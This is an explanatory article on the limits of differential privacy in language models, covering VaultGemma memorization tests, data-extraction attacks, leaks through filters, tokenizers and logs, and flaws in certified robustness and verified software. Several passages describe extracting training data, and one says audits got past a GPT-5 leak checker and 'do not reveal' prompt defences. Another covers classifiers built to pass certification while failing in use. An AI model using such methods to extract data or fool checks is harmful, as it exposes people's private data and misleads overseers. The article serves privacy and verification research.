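| Model | Exact | Within 10% | Within 20% | Exact, best of five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | 7.6% | 12.7% | 18.1% | 9.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.7% | 18.2% | 24.2% | |
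| Gemma 2 2B | 10.9% | 17.1% | 23.2% | 13.6% |
| Gemma 7B | 13.6% | 21.2% | 27.2% | |

VaultGemma reproduced about 1,100 passages exactly, 30% fewer than Gemma 2 2B. The gap narrows to 22% for matches within 20% of the original and widens to 45% when the models have to produce 75 tokens instead of 50 (4.3% for VaultGemma against 7.8% for Gemma 2 2B).

One of the passages that VaultGemma completed contains a hash. Nobody can work out the second half of a hash from the first, so the model must have learned this hash in training. But the passage comes from public boilerplate that websites copy to load a popular code library.

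### Why both results can be right

Text that occurs often enough for a model to memorize it can still be a tiny share of the training data. Suppose that each of the 1,100 contest passages occurs 100 times in VaultGemma's data. They would make up less than one passage in a million, so Google's sample of a million would contain about one of them and could easily contain none. The contest passages are only a selection of such text, so the true share is probably higher, and a second sample of the same size might well produce a few matches.

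The Illinois result does not refute VaultGemma's guarantee. The guarantee covers one sequence at a time and weakens quickly with every copy, and Diwan and colleagues say that it does not extend to their test. The result would count against the guarantee only if the passages had very few copies. For text that nobody could guess, the bound allows VaultGemma to reproduce an average of at most 0.3 of the 14,460 passages if each has seven copies, but thousands if each has twelve. About 1,100 completions of unguessable text with seven copies each would therefore be strong evidence of an error in the proof or the code. Nobody has shown such a case, and standard website code can easily occur far more than twelve times in 13 trillion tokens.

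Many of the passages may also be easy to guess, and DP doesn't stop a model from completing text that it could have predicted anyway. Che, Xu and Yuan (2026), in *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, calculate how unpredictable a secret must be for DP alone to protect it. With δ = 0, an attacker who may make m guesses succeeds with a probability of at most τ if

> unpredictability in bits ≥ ε · log₂ e + log₂(m / τ)

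A secret has b bits of unpredictability if an attacker's best guess, before seeing the model, has a 1 in 2ᵇ chance of being right. For ε = 2, the formula requires about 9.5 bits, or an initial chance of 1 in 740, to keep the risk that a single guess succeeds to 1%. By simple group privacy, each further copy of the secret raises the requirement by up to 2.9 bits. The attacker is assumed to know the rest of the training data, so a paragraph from a software licence may have almost no unpredictability if other documents contain a similar one.

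### Were the passages in the training data?

Diwan and colleagues could not check whether their passages were in VaultGemma's training data, because Google has not published it. The data include web documents, code and science articles, so some overlap with the Pile is very likely, but its size is unknown. *Bag of Tricks for Training Data Extraction from Language Models* (Yu, Pang and colleagues, 2023) reports that GPT-Neo, which trained on the Pile, completes about 37% of the contest passages. None of the models in the Illinois table came close, with or without DP. Perhaps many of the passages were missing from their training data, or were less common there. If so, VaultGemma completed more than 7.6% of the passages it had seen.

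Sources also disagree about whether each passage occurs at least five times in the Pile. Yu and colleagues write that each occurs only once, and Google Research gives no number in its description of the contest. Yu and colleagues may have misread the rule that each prefix has only one continuation. Even if they are right, a passage that occurs once in the Pile could occur many times in VaultGemma's much larger training data. Still, the disagreement makes the usual explanation for the 7.6%, that these passages are frequent, less certain.

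A model can complete a passage that was never in its training data. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on educational web pages. They collected 50-token passages that a model could complete from the first half, deleted every exact copy from the data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of the passages. When they instead deleted all text that shared any five consecutive tokens with a passage, a model trained on the remaining data completed about 1%.

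Liu and colleagues took a random sample of the passages that the new models still completed and found near-copies of every one in the original data, which explains how the models could complete them. Under the strictest filter, more of the remaining passages were simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment with a different model and found that many of the memorized passages were licences and other boilerplate.

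Unless the text is predictable, a model that completes a passage was usually trained on something very similar, though not necessarily on that exact passage.

GPT-2 was not trained on the Pile, so its completion rate gives a rough idea of how much of VaultGemma's 7.6% guessing could explain. Wizwand's *Training Data Extraction on The Pile (train)*, an online list of benchmark results, lists an exact completion rate of 1.9% for the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2. The figure seems to come from *Controlling the Extraction of Memorized Data from Large Language Models via Prompt-Tuning* (2023), which used the same contest passages. If the figure is right, guessing probably explains only part of VaultGemma's rate.

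### How much did DP help?

The 30% gap is a poor estimate of DP's effect. Gemma 2 2B has about twice as many parameters as VaultGemma, and larger models generally memorize more. Llama 3.2 1B is close to VaultGemma in size, but Meta trained it on different data with different methods. VaultGemma is also worse at predicting text overall, so it would probably complete fewer of the predictable passages even if it had memorized just as much. These differences make DP look more effective than it was on these passages. But the Illinois researchers deliberately chose text with many copies, where DP helps least. Its effect could be much larger for text that occurs only once.

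### The search for personal details

Diwan and colleagues also tried to extract personal details from VaultGemma. They made 200 queries, each combining one of ten common first names with one of six short openings about a phone number, an email address or a billing address. They then searched the web for the model's output. In two cases (1%), they confirmed that the details belonged to a real person. The paper describes one of these people, an employee of a London council. VaultGemma gave the person's full name, the correct employer and website, and an email address that exists. It also gave a phone number, but the paper confirms only the country code.

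The 1% figure comes from 200 queries, but these produced at most 60 different answers. Six openings and ten names make at most 60 different prompts, and the researchers always took the model's most likely output, so repeating a prompt gave the same answer. Each answer was therefore counted more than three times on average.

The search also has no baseline for chance. A model that has learned how British councils write their email addresses could attach a common first name and surname to a council's web address, and some of the results would belong to real people who were not in its training data. The researchers could have estimated how often this happens by combining names and employers at random and checking those too. They correctly write that their finding is not "calibrated evidence of memorization". Even if VaultGemma did memorize this person's details, they may have appeared on many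 pages, as work contact details often do, and the guarantee does little to protect details repeated in this way.

### A test with known copies

*Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* avoids most of these problems, though it tests fine-tuning rather than pretraining. The November 2026 experiment used 800 email addresses and phone numbers, each appearing between 1 and 50 times in the fine-tuning data. The researchers fine-tuned each of four models in three ways: normally, with gradient clipping but no noise, and with DP at ε = 5. They then gave the models the text just before each secret. The table shows how many of the secrets that appeared 50 times were extracted.

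| Model | Normal training | Clipping only | DP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 61.7% | 83.3% | 0% |
| VaultGemma 1B | 45.8% | 45.0% | 0% |

None of the 9,600 attempts extracted a secret from the models trained with DP, regardless of the number of copies. This result is far better than the guarantee requires, since the bound for 50 copies is ε = 250. Clipping alone did not prevent extraction, so the noise contributed to the protection.

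Part of the reason may be that some of the models learned very little. The researchers also tested whether the models could tell if one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. With DP, VaultGemma's accuracy fell from 54.1% to 32.4%, no better than guessing, so its zero extraction rate is not very informative. Gemma 2 2B is more convincing because its accuracy fell only from 86.5% to 73.8%, while extraction of secrets repeated 50 times fell from 100% to zero.

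The experiment doesn't contradict the Illinois result, because it stopped at 50 copies and a popular passage may occur thousands of times in pretraining data. As expected, VaultGemma's private pretraining did not protect the new data used in fine-tuning. In a further experiment with different training settings, the researchers fine-tuned VaultGemma non-privately and extracted 97.5% of the secrets that had 50 copies and 4.4% of those that appeared only once.

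### What a fair test would report

Google does not seem to have replied publicly to the Illinois study or released a newer VaultGemma. In July 2026 its product page, *VaultGemma*, still listed only the one-billion-parameter model and said that Google had trained it with DP "to prevent memorization and leaking of training data examples". That claim is reasonable for text that occurs once in the training data, but too broad for text that occurs many times.

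In a May 2026 blog post, *Two numbers from VaultGemma*, Dreben argues that nobody can settle the disagreement because neither side committed to a test in advance, and compares this to a clinical trial that measures twelve outcomes and reports only the four that improved. Dreben wants developers to publish, before release, which tests they will accept as evidence of leakage, how many queries each test allows and what result would count against them.

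Registering a test in advance would make it harder to dismiss an unwelcome result, but a developer could still register an easy test, so the test's design matters at least as much as its timing. If Google had registered its own test, VaultGemma would have passed, and readers would know no more about memorization of repeated text than they do now.

In a fair report, the developer would first explain how it chose the passages, and would give separate results for randomly chosen text and for text that occurs often. It would also state how many training sequences contain each passage or a near-copy of it. With those counts, it could show how extraction rises with the number of copies, as in the fine-tuning experiment. For Gemma 2 2B without DP, the extraction rate was 0.8% for secrets that appeared once, 46.9% for those that appeared five times and 88.1% for those that appeared ten times. People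 could judge their own risk much better from a similar curve for VaultGemma than from either 0% or 7.6%.

To measure the effect of DP, the developer would need a second model with the same size, data and training recipe, but without the clipping and noise. The developer should test both models on passages that were certainly not in the training data, to control for guessing. It should also report what kind of text the models reproduced, since reproducing one medical letter is a more serious privacy failure than reproducing a thousand software licences.

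The test also has to attempt extraction. Hayes and colleagues found that membership scores are a poor substitute. In the fine-tuning experiment, the best of these scores ranked an extracted secret above one that was not extracted only 69% of the time. Che and colleagues built a model that passed the standard audits, although a single prompt made it reproduce a hidden text word for word.

Only Google can run the whole test on VaultGemma, because only Google has the training data. Outsiders could run it on a smaller model that they trained with differential privacy on public text, where they can count the copies themselves.

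## Check the parts of the system outside the guarantee

A training guarantee covers only the data that went into the private training run. Most people, however, use a language model as part of an assistant, which also has filters, stored documents and logs. Suppose a hospital takes an existing chat model, fine-tunes it with DP on patients' letters and builds an assistant around it. A patient's phone number could be in any of these places:

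| Where the number is | Does the fine-tuning guarantee cover it? |
|---|---|
| Letters used for fine-tuning | Yes |
| Web text used to pretrain the base model | No |
| Text used to build the tokenizer | No |
| Data that a filter or deduplication program consults | Not unless the privacy accounting includes that step |
| Example letters in the prompt | No, but a separate DP method can |
| Retrieved documents and saved memories | No |
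| Users' questions and the logs of them | No |

### Private fine-tuning on unprotected pretraining

The largest gap is usually the pretraining data. In *Position*, an essay on public pretraining, Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022) object to calling a model "private" when only its fine-tuning was private. In their example, a hypothetical company fine-tunes GPT-2 on its customers' messages with ε = 0.1 and promises that the result preserves privacy. When a man called Peter W. starts a sentence about his phone number, the model completes it correctly and adds his fax number and addresses. The company's guarantee still holds, because GPT-2 learned the number during pretraining, from a document that Peter W. had sent to the government years earlier. Peter W. is a real person, and GPT-2 did memorize his number.

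He had published the number himself, but GPT-2's training data also included a transcript of several thousand chat messages about politics and society, whose writers probably didn't know anyone had recorded them. In another case, a programmer reportedly uploaded the key to a cryptocurrency wallet to GitHub by mistake. The coding assistant Copilot memorized the key, and another user withdrew the money.

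The essay argues that training on public data can do harm beyond the original publication, comparing the model to someone who collects a person's scattered public details and posts them in one place. Explaining the guarantee better may not be enough, because people already find DP hard to understand and would also need to know which of their data counts as "public". The essay warns that disappointed users may then stop trusting DP even where it covers all their data, as in a census.

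The reply to these objections is that no alternative to non-private pretraining gives comparable accuracy. On ImageNet, a test with 1,000 kinds of photographs, the best model trained privately from scratch reached 39.4% at ε = 8. A model pretrained on 4 billion web images and then privately fine-tuned reached 86.8% at ε = 1, about as good as the best non-private model trained on ImageNet alone. For language, *Advancing Differential Privacy* (2023) reports only modest losses in performance when researchers privately fine-tuned models such as BERT and GPT-2. VaultGemma has since shown that private pretraining is possible, but it performs about as well as non-private models from five years earlier.

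These figures may overstate how well the method works, because the "private" test data often closely resemble the public data. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) notes that the more similar the two datasets are, the more pretraining helps, but the harder it is to believe that one is sensitive and the other is not. When the datasets differ, pretraining may help less. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) proves for a simple kind of network that pretraining can even give worse results than training from scratch. In one medical study, privately fine-tuned models did come close to non-private accuracy on chest X-rays. But Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini point out that the study had no comparison with private training from scratch, so it doesn't show how much the pretraining contributed.

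The accuracy argument is a good reason to use private fine-tuning, but it doesn't justify the label. The hospital could avoid the problem by saying that its guarantee covers the letters and that the base model has none.

Choosing the public data can leak private information, just as choosing a learning rate can, if the hospital keeps whichever mixture of web text works best on its letters. *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* (2026) solves this by using one part of the private data to choose the mixture with DP and the rest for fine-tuning. Since no record is in both parts, the total ε is the larger of the two values, not their sum. However, this split leaves less data for fine-tuning.

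### What private fine-tuning leaves in the model

*Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* (Marek, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) measures how much memorized text remains in Pythia 1B, which was pretrained without DP, after private fine-tuning. After most kinds of private fine-tuning, the model could still reproduce more than 460 of the memorized passages tested. The exception was prefix tuning, which trains a small addition to the model's input and leaves its weights unchanged. It reduced the number to about 430, but only at ε = 0.1.

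Further training can also make memorized details easier to extract. In *Sleeping Secrets*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six models on guesses written by a language model, with no genuine private data. The share of private associations they could recover rose by 6 to 21 percentage points. A customer who fine-tunes a base model may therefore expose people whose data the customer has never seen. The post-processing rule would limit this exposure if the base model had been privately pretrained.

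The pretraining and fine-tuning data can also overlap. If a patient's letter is already in the pretraining data, removing it from the fine-tuning data would not remove it from the model, so the guarantee gives that letter little protection. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* avoided this by fine-tuning GPT-J 6B on Wikipedia articles written after 2020, too late to be in its pretraining data. A hospital using a model with undisclosed training data can't check for overlap in the same way.

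Marek and colleagues argue that even data that merely resemble the pretraining text leak more than dissimilar data at the same ε. At ε = 8, their strongest membership test had an average AUC of 78% for similar data and 73% for dissimilar data. The difference is small, and it was reversed for one of the four fine-tuning methods.

The paper also reports average AUCs of 61% and 64% for membership tests at ε = 0.1, which are too high to be explained by leakage under a valid guarantee. Leaving δ aside, DP limits the AUC of any membership test to e^ε / (1 + e^ε), which is 52.5% at that ε. Either the training examples differed from the comparison examples in some other way, or there was an error in the test or the training code. The paper's advice to use an ε below 0.1 partly depends on these figures.

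If the hospital uses its model to write artificial letters, they too may contain text that the base model memorized from the web. The guarantee for the patients' records doesn't cover that text. Ponomareva and colleagues therefore advise developers of synthetic data to understand every component of the model that generates it.

### Data preparation before private training

The proof for DP-SGD starts from the dataset that the training program receives. By then, a developer has usually removed duplicates and unusual records, and these steps can make one person's record affect whether other people's records are kept.

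*Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi et al., 2023) showed this for deduplication. Some deduplication programs delete every copy of a repeated item. If an image has 256 near-copies in a collection, such a program deletes them when that image is present and keeps them when it is absent. The datasets with and without the image therefore differ by one record before deduplication but by about 256 afterwards, while DP-SGD adds only enough noise to hide a difference of one.

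They measured the effect on small photographs by planting near-copies of a target image, deduplicating the data and training 128 models with DP-SGD.

| Stated ε | Audited ε for the whole process |
|---|---|
| 1 | at least 7.5 |
| 1.5 | at least 17 |
| 3 | at least 22 |

With only 128 models, the larger values probably also depend on an assumption about how the leakage is distributed. The cause is clear, though. The DP-SGD calculation was correct for the deduplicated dataset, but a guarantee for the people whose data the developer collected would have to include the deduplication.

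Debenedetti and colleagues still recommend removing duplicates, because repeated text leaks much more without it. That seems right for web data, where an attacker must plant copies of a record they already know. The same caution applies to VaultGemma. Its guarantee is defined over sequences formed after sampling and packing, so it doesn't cover any effect that one document had on the filtering of others.

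A developer can also try to include the data preparation in the proof. *Provable Privacy with Non-Private Pre-Processing* (Hu, Sanyal and Schölkopf, 2024) bounds the total privacy loss by combining the usual loss for one record with a second term, which grows with the number of other records that one record can affect and with how much it can change them. The extra loss is small if a record can only shift an average slightly, but the bound will be weak if a record can cause the deletion of 256 others. The result for DP-SGD also assumes limits on how sharply the training error can change, which would be hard to verify for a large language model. Alternatively, the developer can design the preparation using only public data, or make the preparation private too, though making it private adds code that could contain errors.

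The tokenizer is also built from the data. GPT-2's vocabulary has separate tokens for several Reddit usernames because they appeared so often in the text used to build it. Debenedetti and colleagues recovered the whole vocabulary using only queries, about 820 million of them. If a model's weights are public, anyone can read its tokenizer directly. Exposing usernames from a public website does little harm, but a tokenizer built from medical records could contain a patient's rare surname. Using an existing tokenizer avoids exposing new records this way.

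### Filters that consult private data

The post-processing rule doesn't cover an output filter that uses the training data. Some filters compare each answer with the training text and block exact copies, so a blocked answer reveals that the text was in the data.

GitHub's Copilot had a filter of this kind. Debenedetti and colleagues checked which pieces of a public program the filter blocked, and inferred that the training data ended in October 2021. This exposed nobody, but a second experiment showed that such a filter could leak secrets. They added 1,000 artificial security keys to the list of blocked text for GPT-Neo, then recovered about 90% of them by observing what the filter blocked, using around 340,000 queries per key. Private training could not have prevented this, because the model had never trained on the keys.

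A filter that checks answers for anything resembling a phone number doesn't have this weakness, because its behaviour doesn't depend on whose numbers are in the data. Developers who block exact training text should say so and not claim that the model's ε applies to the whole system.

### Private examples in the prompt

Instead of fine-tuning a model, a company can put a few example records in each prompt, which is called in-context learning. It may prefer this because, as *Public Data Assisted Differentially Private In-Context Learning* (2025) notes, private fine-tuning is expensive, makes it hard to replace data later and doesn't work on models that the company can reach only through another company's servers.

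Several methods protect these examples with DP. Suppose the hospital has 20 letters labelled "urgent" or "not urgent". The program divides them into ten groups of two, runs the model on a new letter once with each group, and counts the answers. One example can change only one group's answer, so the program adds noise to the counts to mask that change and returns the label with the highest noisy count. For longer answers, it can turn each group's answer into a list of numbers called an embedding, average the embeddings, add noise, and return the prepared answer whose embedding is closest to the result.

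Each answer uses the private examples again and so adds to the total ε, while answers from a privately trained model add nothing.

*SnapAudit* (Xia, Liu and Xiong, 2025) audited four of these methods on Llama 3.1 8B. An audit usually needs very many queries to the model. Without noise, the model's answers hardly vary when it always picks the most likely word, so *SnapAudit* avoids most of the queries by collecting noiseless answers and then simulating the noise hundreds of thousands of times. The table shows the average audited ε for an attacker who sees only the output.

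| Method | Task | Proved ε = 1 | Proved ε = 4 | Proved ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting on a label | Sorting news | 0.94 | 3.93 | 7.88 |
| Combining label probabilities | Sorting news | 0.76 | 3.63 | 6.72 |
| Averaging embeddings | Summaries | 0.67 | 2.81 | 5.61 |
| Counting keywords | Summaries | 0.79 | 3.67 | 6.62 |

These values are much closer to the proved ε than those for trained models, where the best text canaries gave an audited ε of about 1 against a proved ε of 4. Here the auditor can directly test whether a planted example is in the prompt, and the example's effect on the vote is almost as large as the proof allows. Users of these methods should therefore not expect much more privacy than the stated ε provides.

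The audit also found two design errors, which Xia and colleagues corrected before measuring the values in the table. The voting method used a textbook formula that gives too little noise when ε is large, and at a stated ε of 16 the audited value was 17.3. The method that averages embeddings was designed for a sensitivity of 1, but two embeddings of length 1 can point in opposite directions and so lie 2 apart. With T groups, the correct sensitivity is 2/T. This error is harmless with two or more groups, but with one group the program adds half the noise it needs, and a stated ε of 8 gave an audited value of 13.0.

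In *ContextLeak*, Choi, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested larger models, including GPT-4.1, and also found that leakage from two of these methods rose with ε. For the same kind of voting, their audited values stopped rising at large ε, well below the proved values. They suggest the proofs may be too pessimistic when there are many groups. A weaker test in *ContextLeak* probably explains at least part of the gap, since Xia and colleagues came within 2% of the proved value for voting at ε = 4 and 8.

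Choi and colleagues also tested three defences that have no proof. Two were instructions to the model not to reveal its examples, and in the third, GPT-5 checked every answer for leaks. The GPT-5 check stopped a crude request to print all the examples, but under all three defences the audit could always tell whether a known string was in the prompt. These defences therefore can't replace a bound on ε. They may still be useful, because detecting a known string is much easier than reading an unknown patient's letter.

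The DP methods made answers worse even before they added noise, because each prompt contained only two examples instead of all 20. They also protect only the examples, not the new letter that the hospital wants to classify, which goes into every prompt unchanged.

### Retrieved documents, memories and logs

Many assistants search a collection of documents and copy the relevant ones into the prompt. Saved memories, such as a note that a user has diabetes, also reach the model through the prompt. The model's training guarantee doesn't cover this text, even if pretraining and fine-tuning were both private.

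DP is poorly suited to most of this. It limits how much any one record can affect an answer, but a doctor who asks for a patient's latest test result wants an answer that depends entirely on one record. The hospital instead needs access controls that limit which patients' documents the assistant can retrieve for each user. DP is more useful for answers that should reflect many records, such as a summary of common complaints.

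Logs can leak information between users. Some security filters store everyone's queries and reject a new one that closely resembles an earlier one, because attackers often send many similar queries from different accounts. Debenedetti and colleagues tested such a filter on an image classifier. They submitted 1,000 images that other users had supposedly sent and 1,000 that nobody had, and used the filter's rejections to tell the two groups apart without error. A service that stores a chatbot's answers so that people can check whether the chatbot wrote a text can leak information in the same way. Anyone who guesses an answer closely enough can confirm that another user received it.

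DP limits what people can learn from a result, but not what the operator sees while producing it or keeps in its logs. In 2022, Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini described a resulting trade-off. A large pretrained model loses less accuracy under private fine-tuning, which is good for the people in the fine-tuning data, but it is too big to run on a phone, so users have to send their questions to a company. A smaller model could keep those questions on the phone, but it might be accurate enough only if the company fine-tunes it without DP. Small models have improved since then, which makes the trade-off less severe.

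Logs can also become training data, as some ChatGPT conversations did for GPT-6 Astra. A phone number typed into a chat could then end up in a later model's pretraining data, where no known guarantee covers it.

### What a model can infer without a leak

A model can also reveal something about people whose data was not in its training set. If a woman writes that she is tired of night shifts on the ward and that her tram was late again, a language model may guess that she is a nurse in a large city, and roughly what she earns. The guess draws on patterns in millions of other texts, such as how nurses write and which cities have trams. It may be right even though her own data had no effect on the training and ε is therefore 0 for her.

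An image classifier can be accurate using only the general knowledge it gained in pretraining. According to Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini, OpenAI's CLIP model correctly labels 96.2% of the photographs in CIFAR-10 without fine-tuning on that dataset. Skipping fine-tuning keeps the fine-tuning data perfectly private, and CLIP is still nearly as accurate as the best models that did train on it.

Removing names from a text does not reliably protect against such guesses. Choi and colleagues, citing Staab and colleagues, warn that someone may still be able to identify a person by piecing together the remaining details.

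A disclosure is a leak rather than an inference if the model would not have given the same answer when trained without that person's data. Peter W.'s phone number is almost certainly a leak, because nobody can work out a phone number from general patterns, whereas the nurse's income is an inference. DP limits only leaks. It is meant to let a model learn general patterns, so a better private model may also be better at guessing facts about strangers.

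## Apply the same checks to other formal guarantees about AI

Differential privacy is one of several kinds of mathematical proof about AI systems. Others concern whether a small change to a picture can change a classifier's answer, or whether a program does what its specification requires. The earlier checks on ε work for these proofs too, as five questions:

1. Is the proved property the one that people want? VaultGemma's proof protects a sequence of text, while most people want protection for a person.
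2. Do the proof's assumptions hold? Many developers calculated ε for Poisson sampling and then shuffled their data.
3. Is the number strong enough? At ε = 8, a 10% suspicion can become near-certainty.
4. Does the code match the proof? One program added 1/4,096 of the noise it needed.
5. Does the proof cover the whole system? Private fine-tuning does not protect the documents that an assistant retrieves.

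Certified robustness and formally verified software have both been around long enough that outsiders have found where they fail. A newer proposal is to use proofs to make AI safe in general.

### Certified robustness

People can often make an image classifier give a wrong answer by changing a picture too slightly for anyone to notice. Researchers proposed many defences, but stronger attacks later defeated most of them. Certified robustness instead provides a proof that, for a given picture, no change below a stated size can alter the answer.

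Randomized smoothing, a way to get such proofs for large networks, grew out of differential privacy. An early version had the name "PixelDP" and used inequalities from the privacy literature. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, improved the guarantee. The method works with any classifier:

1. Make many copies of the picture and add random Gaussian noise, with standard deviation σ, to every pixel value.
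2. Run the classifier on each copy.
3. Give the answer that the classifier chose most often.

Suppose the classifier chooses the winning answer with probability at least p, and every other answer with probability at most q. The final answer then stays the same for every change to the picture that is shorter than

> R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q))

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ. With σ = 0.5, p = 90% and q = 10%, the radius R is about 0.64. To get the length of a change, square the change in every pixel value, add up the squares and take the square root. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a change of length 1 could alter one pixel completely, or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps on the usual 255-step scale.

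In DP, noise hides whether a record is present, and here it hides a small change to the picture. If the picture changes by a length d, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves by d, but the old and new clouds still overlap heavily when d is small compared with σ. With two possible answers, the probability of the winning one falls at most to

> Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

which stays above one half as long as d is less than σ · Φ⁻¹(p). This is the same curve as in Gaussian differential privacy, with μ = d/σ.

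Cohen and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet:

| Length of change | Noise σ | Photographs with a certified correct answer | Accuracy on unchanged photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 37% | 57% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 19% | 57% |
| 3 | 1 | 12% | 44% |

Protection against larger changes needs more noise, which lowers accuracy, much as a smaller ε does. Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so the program estimates it, usually from 100,000 noisy copies with a 0.1% chance of error. Even if all the copies get the same answer, the certified radius is at most about 3.8σ.

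The proved property is much narrower than what most people mean by "robust". Brightening a whole colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels by one step out of 255 is invisible, but this change has a length of about 1.5. By the table, at most 37% of the photographs have a certified correct answer for a change that long. Rotating the photograph usually changes the pixel values far more. The classifier may well classify both versions correctly, but the proof doesn't show it. The theorem also shows only that the answer won't change, not that it is right. Each new photograph needs its own certificate.

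### How rounding breaks the proof

Other methods use a program called a verifier to analyse the network's calculations and try to prove that every picture within a certain distance of the original gets the same answer. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) looked for exceptions inside regions that a verifier had certified, testing 64 pictures with each of five common ways of running the same kind of network. They found a picture that the network classified differently in 82 of the 320 cases, and at least once with each of the five ways of running it.

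The verifier did not account for the way computers round. Because a computer rounds after every step, its result can depend on the order of the steps. If it keeps three significant digits, 1,000 + 1 − 1,000 gives 0, but 1,000 − 1,000 + 1 gives 1. Different chips and software libraries add numbers in different orders, so the network that runs can produce slightly different results from the one in the proof.

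This does not mean that certificates often fail, because Jia and Rinard had adjusted the brightness of each picture until the verifier could only just certify it. A more conservative verifier certified 29 of the 32 original digits but none of the adjusted ones, and they could get a false certificate from it only by designing the network themselves. They warn that claiming a slightly smaller region than the verifier certified does not really fix the problem. The proof has to account for rounding in the particular software that runs the network, or the network has to use numbers so coarse that rounding errors disappear.

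Randomized smoothing has a similar flaw. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, give an example with a certified radius of 1.26 where a change of about 0.8 alters the answer. They relate it to the rounding flaw that Mironov found in DP software. Their fix adds almost no computing time for images and leaves the certificates nearly unchanged for the ordinary classifiers they tested.

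The flaw therefore matters most when a developer wants to cheat. Voráček and Hein proved that a classifier could receive certificates of radius 3 for 1,000 test photographs even though a change of length 1 or less would alter its answer on every one. They compare this to the diesel scandal, in which carmakers detected the laboratory test and faked lower emissions.

Verifiers that do allow for their own rounding can still miss deliberate cheating. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built digit classifiers whose accuracy was 98.1% on some combinations of hardware and software and 0.1% on others. Each of the eight verifiers they tested missed some of these classifiers. A regulator who receives a certificate should therefore ask which hardware and software it covers.

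Verifiers can also contain bugs. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest between 13 of these tools. Each tool gained 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one. Eight tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked the required counterexample. An early prototype gave 955 such answers, while the winner, α,β-CROWN, gave one and solved 3,164 problems.

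These counts may be too low, because the organizers usually don't know the right answer in advance. They can tell that a proof is false if another tool produces a valid counterexample, but if every tool misses the counterexample, the false proof earns full points. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes SoundnessBench, which the team behind α,β-CROWN built to address this. Every problem in it has a counterexample, some deliberately hard to find, which serves the same purpose as a canary in a privacy audit. A tool that reports a proof for any of these problems probably has a bug.

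Rounding still causes problems in the contest. Earlier rules allowed counterexamples that missed the requirements by a small margin, so two contradictory answers to one problem could both count as correct. The 2026 rules require each counterexample to be tested with one fixed version of the software, but the organizers admit that borderline cases still depend on how that version rounds.

### Bugs in verified software

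Formal verification can also prove that an ordinary program meets its specification, a precise statement of what the program should do. A computer checks every step of the proof. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months looking for errors in three verified programs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each one keeps copies of the same data on several servers. They found 16 bugs:

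| Where | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Verified protocols | 0 | |
| Shim layer | 11 | A crash at the wrong moment loses saved data |
| Specification | 2 | A server may carry out the same request twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool approves any program |

The shim layer is the code that connects a verified program to the network and the disk. In all three systems, part of this code had no proof. Chapar's proof assumed a network that never loses or repeats a message, but its shim layer used UDP, which can do both. If a single message was lost, a server's users might never see an update. Verdi's shim layer cleared the old backup before it had safely saved the new one, so a crash in between lost data. Verdi's proof also did not cover memory use, and a function generated from verified code could crash a server by using up part of the server's memory.

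These proofs have no ε, but they can still be too weak. Verdi's proof was meant to show that a server never gives a wrong answer, so a server that crashes and gives no answer does not violate the proved property. Nine of the 11 shim-layer bugs could make servers crash or hang.

IronFleet's specification had a gap. If a customer's computer resends a payment request because the first one seems to have been lost, the server should pay only once. IronFleet's program ensured this, but its specification did not require it. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the protection by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. The developers replied that their definition of correctness did not include this property. Privacy units cause the same kind of dispute, because the proof may be valid without covering what users expect.

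The most serious bug was in IronFleet's verification tools. If the proof-search program crashed, another tool reported the error as a success, so even code with a false assertion would pass. The copy of the proof-search program supplied with IronFleet did crash, because it came with incompatible files. The developers fixed both problems.

Verification still seems to have worked very well for the parts it covered. Fonseca and colleagues searched for protocol bugs in the verified systems and found none, while users of four unverified systems reported 12 in one year. The comparison is rough, because the unverified systems were larger and had many more users to notice bugs. But verified components should have fewer bugs, because a mistake in the code can cause a failure only if a second mistake, in the specification or the verifier, hides it.

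The bugs were also concentrated where the proof met the rest of the system, usually in a few hundred lines of code. Fonseca and colleagues built tests for these parts that can automatically detect 13 of the 16 bugs. One test deliberately breaks a program to check whether it still passes verification.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want to prove things about an AI system's effects on the world. Their approach has three parts:

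- **A world model** describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings.
- **A safety specification** defines which effects are acceptable.
- **A verifier** proves that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right, or limits the probability that it doesn't.

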